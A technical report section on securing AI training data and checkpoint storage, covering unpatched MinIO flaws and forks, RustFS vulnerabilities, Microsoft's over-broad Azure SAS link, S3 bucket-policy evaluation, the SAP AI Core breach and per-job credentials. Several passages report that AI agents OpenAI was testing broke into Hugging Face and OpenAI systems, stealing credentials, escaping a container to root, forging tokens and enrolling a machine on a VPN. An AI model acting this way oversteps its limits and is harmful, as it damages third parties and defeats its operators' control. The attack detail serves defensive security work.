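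On 3 December 2025 the company behind MinIO put the project into maintenance mode. Linuxiac's *MinIO Ends Active Development, Steers Users Toward Paid AIStor* reports that it stopped accepting contributions and said it would consider critical security fixes only case by case. The company archived the source code in February 2026, making it read-only, and again in April. MinIO's project page now says nobody maintains the code.

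Vonng, who maintains SILO, an independent continuation (fork) of MinIO's code, lists seven numbered flaws that became public after MinIO's last free release and that MinIO left unpatched in that release.

| Flaw | What the server failed to check | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33322 | That the login service itself signed a token | Log in as anyone |
| CVE-2026-33419 | How often somebody guesses a password | Find user names and passwords |
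| CVE-2026-34204 | That replication instructions come from another store | Make objects permanently unreadable |
| CVE-2026-39414 | The length of a record in a query | Crash the server with one request |
| CVE-2026-41145 | The signature on some uploads | Write as another user |
| CVE-2026-40344 | The sender and permissions of archive uploads | Write without permission |
| CVE-2026-42600 | That a requested file is on the data drive | Read other files on the server |

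CVE-2026-34204 resembles the UID problem on Lustre. When stores copy objects to one another, they add encryption instructions to their requests, and MinIO accepted the same instructions from ordinary clients. A client could use them to damage a checkpoint, leaving its contents on disk but unreadable. OSV's *GHSA-3rh2-v3gr-35p9* (2026) scores this flaw 7.1.

CVE-2026-42600 scores lower because the attacker needs high privileges, but its effect depends on the container. MinIO's official image ran as UID 0 by default, and according to GitLab's copy of the advisory, an attacker can then read any file on the host, including the tokens that Kubernetes gives to its programs.

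An installed system keeps running and does not warn the administrator. Testkube's *minio-2025.10_linux_arm64* reports a vulnerability scan of an image containing the last free release. The scan produced 6 critical and 35 high-severity findings and marked CVE-2026-33322 "Not Fixed". Most of the findings are in other software in the image, some of which an attacker may be unable to reach. Two of the critical findings and seven of the high-severity ones are in MinIO's own code.

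MinIO's project page still recommends compiling from source to get the latest security updates. But that source code lacks the fixes for these flaws, which the company publishes only in AIStor, its commercial successor. Vonng noted in April 2026 that the archived project's security policy also still promised updates for the latest release.

AIStor has a free standalone version, but the distributed version is only for paying customers, according to the project page. A team whose store runs on several machines would therefore have to pay or change software. Vonng puts the price at around 100,000 dollars a year for 400 tebibytes, though he maintains a competing product. Paying customers must also keep upgrading, because expired releases get no more security fixes, according to MinIO's *Software Lifecycle and End-of-Life*. Only customers on the Enterprise tier can have a fix added to the release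 they already run, according to MinIO's *Hotfix Releases*.

### Moving to SILO

SILO is the quickest replacement for a team that runs MinIO on several machines, because it uses the same disk format and settings and the team doesn't have to copy its data. According to SILO's report on its first year, which Vonng published in October 2026, the project made 604 changes, including fixes for all seven flaws. Linuxiac's *Open-Source Community Launches MinIO Fork* confirms that the project is not connected with the company MinIO.

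The same report describes 18 further weaknesses that the project found in MinIO's code. Two of them bear directly on stolen keys:

- In a cluster, a delayed message between servers could restore a user or service account that an administrator had deleted. A key that the team had revoked after a theft could start to work again.
- A client could add some instructions to a signed request without covering them by the signature. One of these instructions overrides the protection that stops users from deleting locked objects.

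These findings come from the fork's maintainer, who benefits if MinIO's last release looks unsafe. But the code is public, so other developers can check the findings.

The greater risk is that few people review the fixes. Vonng wrote none of the code for the April 2026 security release. One AI coding agent drafted each fix, another checked it for flaws, and Vonng read the result, ran the tests and decided whether to accept it. The fix for LDAP password guessing needed three corrections, one of them because the first version also counted successful logins towards the limit. A company that stores valuable model weights in SILO should have its own engineers read the security changes before installing them.

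Vulnerability scanners will probably not help with this decision. Because SILO still uses MinIO's internal package name, scanners often report old MinIO flaws that SILO has already fixed.

### RustFS and other replacements

RustFS, a newer object store written from scratch in Rust, has had several flaws that resemble MinIO's. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68926* (2025) describes the most serious. RustFS servers authenticated to each other with a token that appeared in the public source code. Every installation used the same token, and administrators could not change it. Anyone who could reach the internal port could destroy data, change policies or reconfigure the cluster. IBM made the same mistake in Storage Scale's management interface, but there an attacker could only read information.

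The developers removed the fixed token in version alpha.78. That version still had CVE-2026-22043, which let a restricted credential create an unrestricted service account, so sites also needed alpha.79, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-22043* (2026). As with CVE-2025-62506, the cause was a check that looked only for a denial. GCVE's *GHSA-XGR5-QC6W-VCG9* (2026) describes the flaw as "akin to" the MinIO one, which by then had been public for almost three months.

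RustFS also trusted information that clients supplied about themselves. A bucket policy can restrict a key to certain network addresses, but OSV's *GHSA-fc6g-2gcp-2qrq* (2026) shows that RustFS read the address from a part of the request that the client fills in. Someone with a stolen key could therefore enter a permitted address and use the key from any machine that could reach the store. According to NixOS, versions before beta.12 also let the client supply identity details, such as its user name and groups, which RustFS then checked against the policy. SILO reports that MinIO's last free release had a similar weakness.

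The remaining flaws were checks that the developers had left out or had put in the wrong place:

- RustFS ignored the conditions that a team can attach to a form upload, such as a size limit or a required folder, so the person uploading could write to other locations (GitLab's *CVE-2026-27607* (2026)).
- A user who had permission only to export account settings could also import them, and so gain more rights. The code checked the export permission for both actions, as OSV's *GHSA-vcwh-pff9-64cc* (2026) explains.
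- With the optional FTP service on, any user who could log in to it could read objects, even if a policy explicitly forbade it. OSV's *CVE-2026-55189* (2026) covers every version from alpha.1 until the fix in beta.9.

All of these flaws affected early versions that the developers labelled alpha or beta. The number of advisories is also evidence that people are examining the code and that the developers publish what they find. But the identity checks were still changing as late as beta.12, so a team with valuable checkpoints should not yet rely on RustFS alone to isolate users from one another.

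SeaweedFS, Garage and the object gateway of Ceph, a large open-source storage system, are other candidates. They do not share MinIO's code, but their developers had to write the same checks. Before moving any data, a team can test a candidate with ordinary S3 tools. It can try to upload an object with a valid access key ID and a wrong secret, once for each type of upload its training software uses. It can also try to create a new account with a restricted credential. The store should refuse all of these requests.

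## Bucket policies and shared links: Microsoft's exposed AI research storage

The flaws in MinIO and RustFS came from checks that the server skipped or performed incorrectly. Cloud storage can also expose data when every check works, if somebody grants more access than they intended. In June 2023 the security company Wiz found a link in a public code repository that gave access to an entire storage account in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A storage account holds a customer's containers, which is Azure's name for buckets.

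### One link to a whole storage account

The repository, `robust-models-transfer`, belonged to Microsoft's AI research division and offered code and models for image recognition. Its instructions included an Azure Storage link for downloading the models. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. Wiz found backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The link also granted full control, so anyone who had it could overwrite and delete files.

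The link first appeared in the repository on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, somebody extended it to 6 October 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. By then the link had been public for almost three years and was not due to expire for another 28.

Microsoft (2023) confirmed the cause but gave no figure for the amount of data. It said the backups belonged to two former employees and the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It did not explain how the passwords Wiz found could have posed no risk to other services, though the passwords may have stopped working when the employees left.

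Microsoft regularly scans its public repositories for secrets. The scanner had already detected this link, but the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive.

### Why the account looked private

The researchers had used a shared access signature (SAS), a signed link that lets its holder use Azure storage without an account. A link with the same fault would look roughly like this, shortened and with invented names:

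```
https://labstorage.blob.core.windows.net/models/resnet50.ckpt
    ?ss=b&srt=sco&sp=rwdl&se=2051-10-06T00:00:00Z&sig=...
```

The path points to one model file, but the fields after the question mark set the permissions. `srt=sco` extends the link to the whole account, including its containers and their objects. `sp=rwdl` allows reading, writing, deleting and listing, and `se` sets the expiry date. The last field, `sig`, is an HMAC of these settings, made with the account's secret key.

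Azure verifies the signature much as S3 does, then checks the date and the permissions. The signature in this type of link, called an account SAS, does not cover the path, so a reader can replace `resnet50.ckpt` with the name of any other file in the account and the signature remains valid.

Azure does not need a list of links for this check and does not keep one. Wiz explains that the user's browser downloads the account key and signs the link itself, so Azure records no event when somebody creates a link. The storage account still appears private in its settings, and an administrator cannot look up how many links exist or who has them. Usage logs show only links that somebody has used, and only if the administrator has turned on logging for that account. Wiz also cites a Microsoft report that attackers create such links as a back door into accounts they have already broken into.

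An administrator can cancel an account SAS only by replacing the account key that signed it, which also breaks every other link signed with that key. Withdrawing a link that somebody made for one download years ago is therefore disruptive, even if an administrator happens to know about it.

Azure has safer types of link. An administrator can tie a service SAS to a policy stored on the server, then change or cancel the policy without replacing the account key. A user delegation SAS depends on the identity of the person who creates it and lasts at most seven days. Wiz also recommends a dedicated storage account for anything shared with outsiders. A separate account would have limited the Microsoft exposure to the models, which were already public, although outsiders could still have altered them.

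### Presigned links in S3

Amazon S3's presigned URLs are similar but much narrower in scope. Like any signed S3 request, each is valid for one path and one HTTP method. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes the other limits.

| | Azure account SAS, as Wiz described it | S3 presigned URL |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can open | Up to the whole storage account | One object |
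| Actions | Any combination, up to full control | One, such as downloading or uploading |
| Longest lifetime | No limit | Seven days |
| What ends it early | Replacing the account key | Revoking or expiry of the signer's credentials |

According to AWS's *Overview of presigned URLs*, the signer of a URL must still be authorized when S3 processes a request that uses it. If an administrator takes away a researcher's access to `llm-checkpoints`, the researcher's old links to that bucket stop working.

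A presigned URL is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it as many times as they like until it expires. An upload URL for `step-5000/shard-0042` lets its holder replace the existing shard. A bucket owner can add a rule that refuses signatures older than, for example, ten minutes, or requests from outside a given network. These rules matter most after someone steals a user's secret key, because the thief can keep making new URLs until somebody revokes the key.

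Microsoft's researchers would have had to replace the link every week to publish their models this way. To offer a permanent public download from S3, a team usually opens all or part of a bucket with a bucket policy.

### How S3 decides on a request

Besides the bucket policy, S3 permissions can also come from an identity policy, which is attached to a user or role and lists what that user or role may do. A role is an identity that a program, such as a training job, takes on temporarily. Permissions can also come from access control lists (ACLs), an older mechanism that applies to buckets and objects. Block Public Access is a group of settings that override any policy or ACL that would make data public.

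AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* describes the check on those switches, and AWS (2025) gives the order of the policy checks. After S3 verifies any signature, the decision runs as follows.

1. S3 looks up the Block Public Access settings of the bucket, the account and the company's group of accounts. It refuses the request if any of them prohibits it.
2. It searches every applicable policy for a statement that denies the action. A single match refuses the request, whatever the other policies allow.
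3. If the company has set limits for all its accounts, those must allow the action.
4. S3 looks for a statement that allows the action. If the requester and the bucket belong to the same account, an identity policy or a bucket policy is enough. If they belong to different accounts, the requester needs permission from both.
5. Narrower limits on the requester, such as the session policy of a temporary credential, must usually allow the action too.
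6. If no policy has allowed the action, S3 refuses it.

Administrators can easily misread the fourth step. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* states that an allow in either the identity policy or the bucket policy is enough, even if the other neither allows nor denies the request. A bucket policy that names only the trainer therefore does not keep out a colleague whose identity policy allows full access to S3.

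The fifth step has exceptions. A session policy narrows the access that a bucket policy grants to a role, but not the access it grants to a particular temporary session. A careless bucket policy could therefore give a data loader access to the checkpoints even if a team has limited it to `tokenized-data`.

### A faulty policy for a checkpoint bucket

Suppose a training team wants its jobs to save checkpoints in `llm-checkpoints` and its evaluation programs to read them. Access errors keep stopping the jobs, so an engineer writes this:

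```
{"Version": "2012-10-17", "Statement": [
  {"Effect": "Allow",
   "Principal": "*",
   "Action": ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
   "Resource": ["arn:aws:s3:::llm-checkpoints",
                "arn:aws:s3:::llm-checkpoints/*"]}
]}
```

The errors stop because `"Principal": "*"` means everyone, including people without an AWS account. With Block Public Access off, a stranger can list the bucket, find `step-5000/shard-0042` and download it with an ordinary web request. Removing `s3:ListBucket` would hide the object names, but training software numbers checkpoints predictably, so an attacker could guess the names.

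`s3:PutObject` lets the same stranger upload files, and S3 replaces an existing object if the new one has the same name. The team would lose the old copy unless it had turned on versioning. If the engineer had named the evaluation role instead of `*` and kept the same action list, the bucket would not be public, but an attacker who took over an evaluation job could still overwrite the checkpoints, even though the job only needs to read them.

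The engineer might notice the wildcard and try to limit access to the company's own network by adding a condition on `aws:SourceVpc`, which identifies the private cloud network a request comes from. If the value is `vpc-*`, the condition matches every such network, including one an attacker sets up in their own AWS account. AWS gives a nearly identical policy as an example of a public policy.

A corrected policy names the roles, gives each one only what it needs and fixes the network to a single value:

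```
{"Version": "2012-10-17", "Statement": [
  {"Effect": "Allow",
   "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/trainer"},
   "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
   "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::llm-checkpoints/*"},
  {"Effect": "Allow",
   "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/evaluator"},
   "Action": "s3:GetObject",
   "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::llm-checkpoints/*"},
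  {"Effect": "Deny",
   "Principal": "*",
   "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
   "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::llm-checkpoints/*",
   "Condition": {"StringNotEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d"}}}
]}
```

The wildcard in the last statement is harmless because the statement only denies access. It blocks every read and upload from outside the training network, even with a valid key stolen from a node. It also stops staff from downloading checkpoints through the AWS website, which some teams will find inconvenient.

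A trainer that searches for its latest checkpoint after a crash also needs `s3:ListBucket` on the bucket itself. To keep out colleagues in the same account who have broad identity policies, the team needs another `Deny` statement that covers everyone except the two roles.

### What Block Public Access catches

Block Public Access has four settings, two for ACLs and two for policies. `BlockPublicPolicy` makes S3 reject new public policies, so if it had been on, the engineer could not have saved the faulty version. It does not affect public policies already in place. `RestrictPublicBuckets` restricts access to buckets with such policies to authorized users in the owner's account and Amazon's own services.

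This second switch can unexpectedly cut off a partner company that the policy names explicitly, because S3 treats the whole policy as public if any one statement in it is public. Turning off the switch restores the partner's access but also reopens the bucket to everyone, because the public statement is still in the policy.

AWS recommends turning on the switches for the whole account. If they are on only for one bucket, someone who can edit that bucket's policy may be able to give themselves permission to turn them off.

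The switches apply only to grants that AWS counts as public. A policy that admits a range of internet addresses counts as public only if the range is broader than `/8`. A `/8` range contains 16.7 million addresses, so an attacker might well rent a machine inside one. Requests made with valid keys or presigned URLs also still work, because they come from an identity the policies allow. Similarly, in the Azure case, the public link worked even though the storage account was set to private.

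### Why writing matters as much as reading

Wiz warned that an attacker could have put malicious code into every model in Microsoft's storage account and infected people who trusted the company's repository. The model files used pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call arbitrary functions, so whoever prepares the file can run code on any computer that loads it. Formats that store only numbers and their labels, such as safetensors, do not have this problem. Wiz attributes Microsoft's model files to the TensorFlow library, but pickled `.ckpt` files normally come from PyTorch.

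An attacker with write access to one bucket could therefore gain access to a training node without an account on the cluster or a flaw in its software. From that node, they could exploit the weaknesses of the shared file system.

Altered training data can change what a model learns, even though it does not run code. *Bedrock custom models should not train from publicly accessible s3 buckets*, a rule from the cloud monitoring company Datadog, gives this risk as the reason for checking where training data comes from. Bedrock is Amazon's service for using and adapting AI models. Tampering is also harder to notice than deletion, because a training run continues normally with a few changed records.

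There is no public evidence that anyone altered the files in Microsoft's storage account. However, Microsoft did not mention in its report of the incident that the link allowed writing, and neither company described checking the models for changes. Microsoft had the same problem elsewhere that year. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes SAS links that could have let attackers replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft program for Windows.

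### Open buckets in 2025 and 2026

The security company Tenable provides the most direct figures on AI training data. According to AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025), Tenable found that 14 percent of organizations using Bedrock did not explicitly block public access to at least one bucket of AI training data, and 5 percent had at least one overly permissive bucket. A bucket without the block is still private unless a policy or ACL opens it, so the first figure measures a missing safeguard. The second is closer to measuring exposure, but it does not show how many of those buckets strangers could write to.

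A 2026 exposure at 302.ai, a company that resells access to models from several developers, again involved Azure. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai left a storage bucket open to the public, with 17.6 million files totaling 22.72 terabytes. The files included over 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses, and documents that customers had uploaded. Cybernews found the bucket on 2 August, contacted the company on 11 August and saw that the bucket was closed on 8 September. Cybernews had no evidence that anyone else had downloaded the files.

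Larger AI companies make similar mistakes. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left files in an unsecured data store. Fortune also pointed out that AI coding tools make such files easier to find, because they can write programs that crawl public addresses and guess file names.

Private buckets can also be exposed through keys that end up in public training data. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a 2026 scan of the public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. His company, Truffle Security, found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Some of the Amazon keys belonged to accounts with at least 51.7 terabytes in buckets that had Block Public Access on. The researchers checked only the buckets' settings and sizes, so it is unknown how much of this data the keys could open.

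The scan also found 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access, which an attacker could use to replace models or datasets. Most of the keys had leaked elsewhere before dataset builders copied them along with the surrounding code or web pages. One key appeared in 1,131 datasets. Deleting such a key from one dataset leaves the other copies exposed, so its owner has to revoke it.

### New defaults and the trend

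According to AWS's *ACCT.08*, S3 buckets created on or after 28 April 2023 have Block Public Access on by default. The change does not cover older buckets, and owners can turn the setting off.

Microsoft responded to Wiz's report mainly with better detection. It fixed the fault behind the false positive and extended its scanning of public code on GitHub to any SAS link with excessive permissions or too long a lifetime. It also advised customers to let links expire within an hour, which works for a program that can request new links but not for a download link in a published README. Microsoft promised to build its advice into Azure's default settings but gave no date or list of changes.

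Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that the share of S3 buckets that were effectively public hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 1.48 percent, even though the share with Block Public Access rose from 73 to 79 percent. One likely reason is that the new default protects buckets that would mostly have stayed private anyway, while existing public buckets stay public until someone restricts access. Some of those are public on purpose, for example to serve a website or an open dataset.

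CIO Dive reports that nearly one in ten publicly accessible buckets in Tenable's scans from October 2024 to March 2025 held sensitive data.

Zukas (2026), in *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets*, counted 535,480 buckets on five clouds whose contents anyone could list, with 19.6 billion files. The files included 685,047 of types that usually hold passwords or keys. The count comes from a company that sells VPN subscriptions. It is based on file names and types, without opening any files, and has no separate category for AI data. The company published no earlier count, so the figure cannot show a trend. A team can check its own buckets by trying to list each one from an outside machine without credentials, then trying to upload a small test file.

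## Storage credentials on training nodes: the SAP AI Core case

Even a correct bucket policy lets in anyone who has the right key, and a training node usually has to hold one. In 2024 Wiz studied SAP AI Core, a cloud service for building, training and running AI models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how its researchers started from an ordinary training job and reached other customers' files and keys to cloud storage. Several internal services accepted requests from anyone who could connect to them, so the researchers did not need a flaw in the kernel or the container software.

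### From a training job to other customers' files

SAP ran its customers' jobs on a shared Kubernetes cluster. A customer described a job in a workflow file, and the platform ran it in a pod, a group of one or more containers that run together. Customers could run any code in their pods, as a training service has to allow.

Two controls confined that code. An admission controller, which checks job descriptions before Kubernetes accepts them, blocked dangerous options such as running as root. A second container in each pod, the network proxy Istio, prevented the job from reaching SAP's internal network.

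1. The researchers found two options that the admission controller did not block. One let their container see the processes of the proxy beside it, so they could copy the proxy's access token for the server that configures all the proxies.
2. The other let them choose any UID except 0. They chose 1337, the proxy's own UID. The network rules exempted the proxy's traffic and recognized it by UID, so the researchers could now connect to the internal network.
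3. They found Loki, a log store, which returned its full configuration on request. This included AWS keys for an S3 bucket of logs from SAP's services, which SAP says are not sensitive, and from customers' pods.
4. They found six file shares on Amazon's Elastic File System (EFS), which clients reach over NFS. None required credentials. The shares held code and training datasets in folders named after customer IDs, and the researchers could open them with ordinary NFS tools.
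5. They found Tiller, the server part of an old version of Helm, a tool that installs software on Kubernetes. It gave them keys that could read and change SAP's container images and software packages.
6. Tiller also accepted installation requests, so they had it start a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

Those rights covered the secrets customers had stored with the service. Wiz's account held keys for its S3 data, an SAP database and a container image registry, and the researchers read all of them in plaintext. They could have used the same method to read other customers' keys, which give access to data that SAP does not host.

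| Component | What it accepted | What it did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Network rules | Any process with UID 1337 | Whether the process was the proxy |
| Loki | Any request for its configuration | Who was asking |
| EFS shares | Any client on the internal network | Which customer the client belonged to |
| Tiller | Any request to read or install | Who was asking, and whether they could create administrators |

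The network rules had the same weakness as a Lustre server with the `null` flavor because they relied on a UID that the client could choose. Wiz says open EFS shares are a common problem because the default settings admit any client that can reach the NFS port. EFS can require an AWS identity for each mount and limit the mount to one directory. With those settings on, the researchers would have needed a customer's credential as well as a network connection.

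### SAP's response

Wiz reported its findings to SAP on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February and replaced the affected secrets, but twelve days later the researchers got around the fix with two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May, and Wiz published its report on 17 July. SecurityWeek counts five flaws in all.

*Vulnerabilities Affecting SAP AI Services*, by the SAP security company Onapsis, notes that SAP made all the fixes on its own side and that customers did not need to change anything. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised. A cautious customer would still have replaced the keys stored with the service, because anyone who had used the same attack path earlier could have copied them.

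Sources disagree somewhat about how much AI contributed to the problem. In Schuman (2024), *SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI*, Jeff Pollard of Forrester says that these were mostly configuration faults that could endanger data in any cloud service. Wiz argues that AI services are more exposed because they run customers' code by design. The two views are compatible, since an unprotected log store is an ordinary mistake that is easier to exploit on a training service, where every paying customer can run code near it.

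### How credentials reach a node

A job that reads `tokenized-data` and writes to `llm-checkpoints` can get its storage credentials in several ways, and each exposes them to different people.

| Route | Who on the node can read the credential | How else it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | Processes with the same UID, and root | Crash reports, or a flaw that returns local files |
| Mounted secret file | Users whom the file's permissions admit, and root | Anyone allowed to start pods in the same part of the cluster |
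| Cloud metadata service | Any process that can reach the service | A flaw that makes a program fetch a web address for an outsider |
| Mount token | The owner of the token file, and root | Copies of the user's home directory |

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and passes on to any programs it starts. Setting one is the easiest way to deliver a key to a training program, but every library the program loads can read the key. The value stays the same until the program restarts, so environment variables suit permanent keys better than temporary ones.

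Kubernetes can instead place a secret in the container as a file and update the file while the job runs. Anyone allowed to start a pod in a namespace, a named section of the cluster, can mount any of that namespace's secrets in the pod. Teams that share a namespace can therefore read each other's storage keys without exploiting a vulnerability.

Cloud machines have a metadata service, a web address that only the machine can reach. Programs can request temporary keys from it for the role the operator assigned to the machine. The service does not check which process sent the request, so a container may receive the node's keys unless the operator blocks the address.

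File systems may use a token for the mount, as WEKA does, and programs on the node then need no credential of their own.

### Stolen storage keys at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had identified the attacker, says the intruder harvested "cloud and cluster credentials". OpenAI's August technical report confirms that these included cloud storage credentials.

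The break-in began when one agent uploaded a dataset file crafted to make the Hugging Face server processing it return files from its own disk, including the environment variables of the running program. No attacker code ran on the server at that stage. Another test run later recovered a pair of cloud storage keys from such a server's environment, confirmed that they worked and identified their bucket.

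Delinea's *Every credential was a read* reports that the environment also held a static database password, which an agent used six minutes after it got root on a node. Delinea argues that environment variables have no access control, audit trail or expiry. The claim about access control is slightly too strong, because Linux hides a program's variables from other ordinary users. That protection did not help here because the program itself read out the variables.

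According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents went on to run code on 41 production servers and collect temporary keys from the metadata service. One set of keys could read information about its own node and pod, but Kubernetes refused the agent's requests for wider listings and for secrets. Elsewhere, a server's account could read a secret for the company's cluster management tool, and an agent used that secret to view a whole cluster with administrator-level access, which undid much of the benefit of the narrower role.

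The only customer content the intruders reached was five datasets that seemed related to the agents' test, according to a passage quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The servers processed datasets and did not train models, but a data loader on a training node is similarly exposed because it opens files made by strangers and often has storage keys in its environment.

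### One key for 4,096 nodes, or one per job

Suppose that each of a cluster's 4,096 nodes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromise in a month, independently of the others.

```
chance that one node stays safe    = 1 - 1/10,000 = 0.9999
chance that all 4,096 stay safe    = 0.9999^4096  = 0.664
chance that at least one falls     = 1 - 0.664    = 0.336
```

The chance is about 34 percent in a month and more than 99 percent in a year. An operator of a cluster this size should therefore plan to lose a node and limit what an attacker can get from it.

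Suppose also that the cluster runs 64 jobs, each on its own 64 nodes for the whole month, and that each job saves to its own directory.

| | One key to every bucket on all nodes | A one-hour credential for one directory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one node falls | 34% | 34% |
| What the attacker can reach from one node | All 64 directories and every other bucket | One directory |
| Chance that a given team's directory is exposed | 34% | 0.64% |
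| When a copied credential stops working | When the operator replaces it on 4,096 nodes | Within an hour |

The 0.64 percent is the chance that at least one of the team's own 64 nodes is compromised, or `1 - 0.9999^64`. Giving each job its own credential does not reduce the chance of a break-in, but it makes any one team's loss about 53 times less likely.

The gain shrinks as jobs use more nodes. If one job uses all 4,096 nodes, its directory has a 34 percent chance of exposure under either scheme. The narrower credential then protects only the company's other data, such as older models and raw datasets. The largest run probably has the most valuable weights, and its credential is on the most machines.

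An hour is also long enough to steal a model over a fast connection. At 100 gigabits per second, an attacker could copy a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint like Beam's in about ten minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, it would take about 1.7 hours, so the credential would expire before the copy finished unless the attacker was still on the node and could get a new one.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Nodes typically run the same software image, so one poisoned package can reach all of them. The attacker then gets every job's credential, and the separation into 64 directories does not help. An operator therefore has to guard against both the small breach that independent faults make likely and the total breach that shared software makes possible.

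Shared credentials also created a risk at OpenAI, where many research containers used the same credential for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents combined that credential with a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs in early July, before the break-in at Hugging Face, which the agents reached through another Artifactory flaw.

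### From a container to root on the node

The calculation also assumes that an attacker on a node gets only one job's credential. On a node that runs containers for several customers, this depends on the containers staying isolated from each other. In a container escape, code inside a container uses a flaw in the host's kernel, or in the privileged software that starts containers, to run on the host, often as root.

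Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes such a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the machine's GPUs and which many AI cloud services use. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program with high privileges on the host. The helper inherited environment variables from the container's image, which the customer provides. A customer could set a variable that made the helper load code from the image and run it as root on the host. The attacker needed only permission to start a container from an image of their choice, which GPU clouds give their customers.

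The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, affects versions up to 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 are affected only in one operating mode. Version 1.17.8 fixes it, and sites that cannot upgrade can switch off the helper. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* and Wiz both rate its severity 9.0 out of 10. The researchers reported the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Three days later, CISA knew of no exploitation and rated the technical impact as total, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*.

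Wiz describes the victims as the other customers on the same machine. Root on the host can read the environment variables, secret files and tokens of every other container there. A shared file system can make the damage much wider. If the node mounts a whole Lustre file system, root can also open the checkpoints of customers who have never run a job on that machine.

Nodemaps on nodes reserved for one tenant, or Kerberos, limit this attack as they limit any other by root on a node.

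A container escape has also happened outside a researcher's demonstration. On 19 July 2026 OpenAI's agents adapted published attack code for a recent Linux kernel flaw to the machine they were on, got from a container to root on the node, and then gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster. OpenAI afterwards required all jobs in that research environment to run in small virtual machines, and Wiz recommends virtualization as a strong barrier between customers.

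A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself give an attacker the host. But the virtual machine protects shared storage only if the operator exposes no more than one tenant's directory to it, because a customer with root inside it can reach any exposed directory without escaping.

### Credentials that last as long as the job

The usual alternative to a permanent key on each node is a temporary credential for each job.

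1. The scheduler starts the job and gives it a signed statement of its identity, for example that it is job 812 of the vision team.
2. The job sends the statement to a token service.
3. The service verifies the signature and returns temporary keys that work only for `llm-checkpoints/job-812/`.
4. The job repeats the exchange before the keys expire.

When the job ends, the scheduler stops issuing statements and the last keys soon expire. Until then, an attacker with root on one of the job's nodes can carry out steps 2 to 4 just as the job does. The keys' short lifetime limits the attacker mainly after they lose access to the node.

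The object store also has to enforce the limits on a credential. In October 2025, MinIO fixed a flaw that let a restricted credential create an unrestricted account. Many shared file systems do not accept such credentials, although the planned GSSIAM flavor would let Lustre accept cloud tokens.

Anyone with a token-signing key can issue tokens at will. During the July intrusion, an agent used stolen Hugging Face signing material to forge a token, then downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. At OpenAI, agents with a stolen signing key could make new administrator tokens whenever they needed them, so they did not have to leave any software on the system. Operators should keep signing keys off every machine that runs customers' code.

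### Separate keys for reading and writing

A job can also use separate credentials, so that the data loader can only read `tokenized-data` and the checkpoint service can only write to the job's own directory. An attacker who takes over the loader through a malicious dataset then can't use its key to change any checkpoint. This separation works only if the two programs run under different UIDs or in different containers, and root on the node can still read both keys.

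Denying training machines permission to read checkpoints helps even if an attacker gains root access to one of them, because each machine in a large job holds only part of the model. If a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint is split evenly over 768 machines, each has about 10 gigabytes of it. With a write-only key, the attacker gets only that part, but a key that can read checkpoints would let them download all of it.

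A job has to read its last checkpoint when it restarts after a crash. The token service could issue a read key at startup that expires within minutes, but an attacker could crash the job to obtain one. An attacker with a write key can also replace good checkpoints with damaged ones, unless the bucket keeps old versions and the job is not allowed to delete them.

### Limits on where a key works

A rule that accepts a key only from the training network makes a stolen key useless on the attacker's own computer. But the attacker can still send requests from the compromised node and pass the data on from there. To prevent this, the operator also has to restrict the node's outgoing connections, preferably on equipment that root on the node does not control. SAP's restriction ran inside the customer's pod, where changing the UID was enough to bypass it.

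Such a rule also depends on who can join the network. At Hugging Face, the agents stole credentials for the company's VPN, which connects outside computers to an internal network. They used the credentials to enroll a machine hosted elsewhere, which got them past the network restrictions on the company's code repositories. A storage rule that admits the whole VPN would fail in the same way. Admitting only the training nodes' subnets would be safer.

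### Thousands of requests to the token service

Temporary credentials make every job depend on the token service, and the load on that service comes in bursts. If a job starts on 4,096 nodes with eight GPUs each, and each GPU's process requests its own credential, the service receives 32,768 requests almost at once. A service that can handle 1,000 per second would need 33 seconds. If each process also starts four data-loading programs that request credentials separately, the service would need almost three minutes. Processes usually repeat requests that time out, which adds to the queue.

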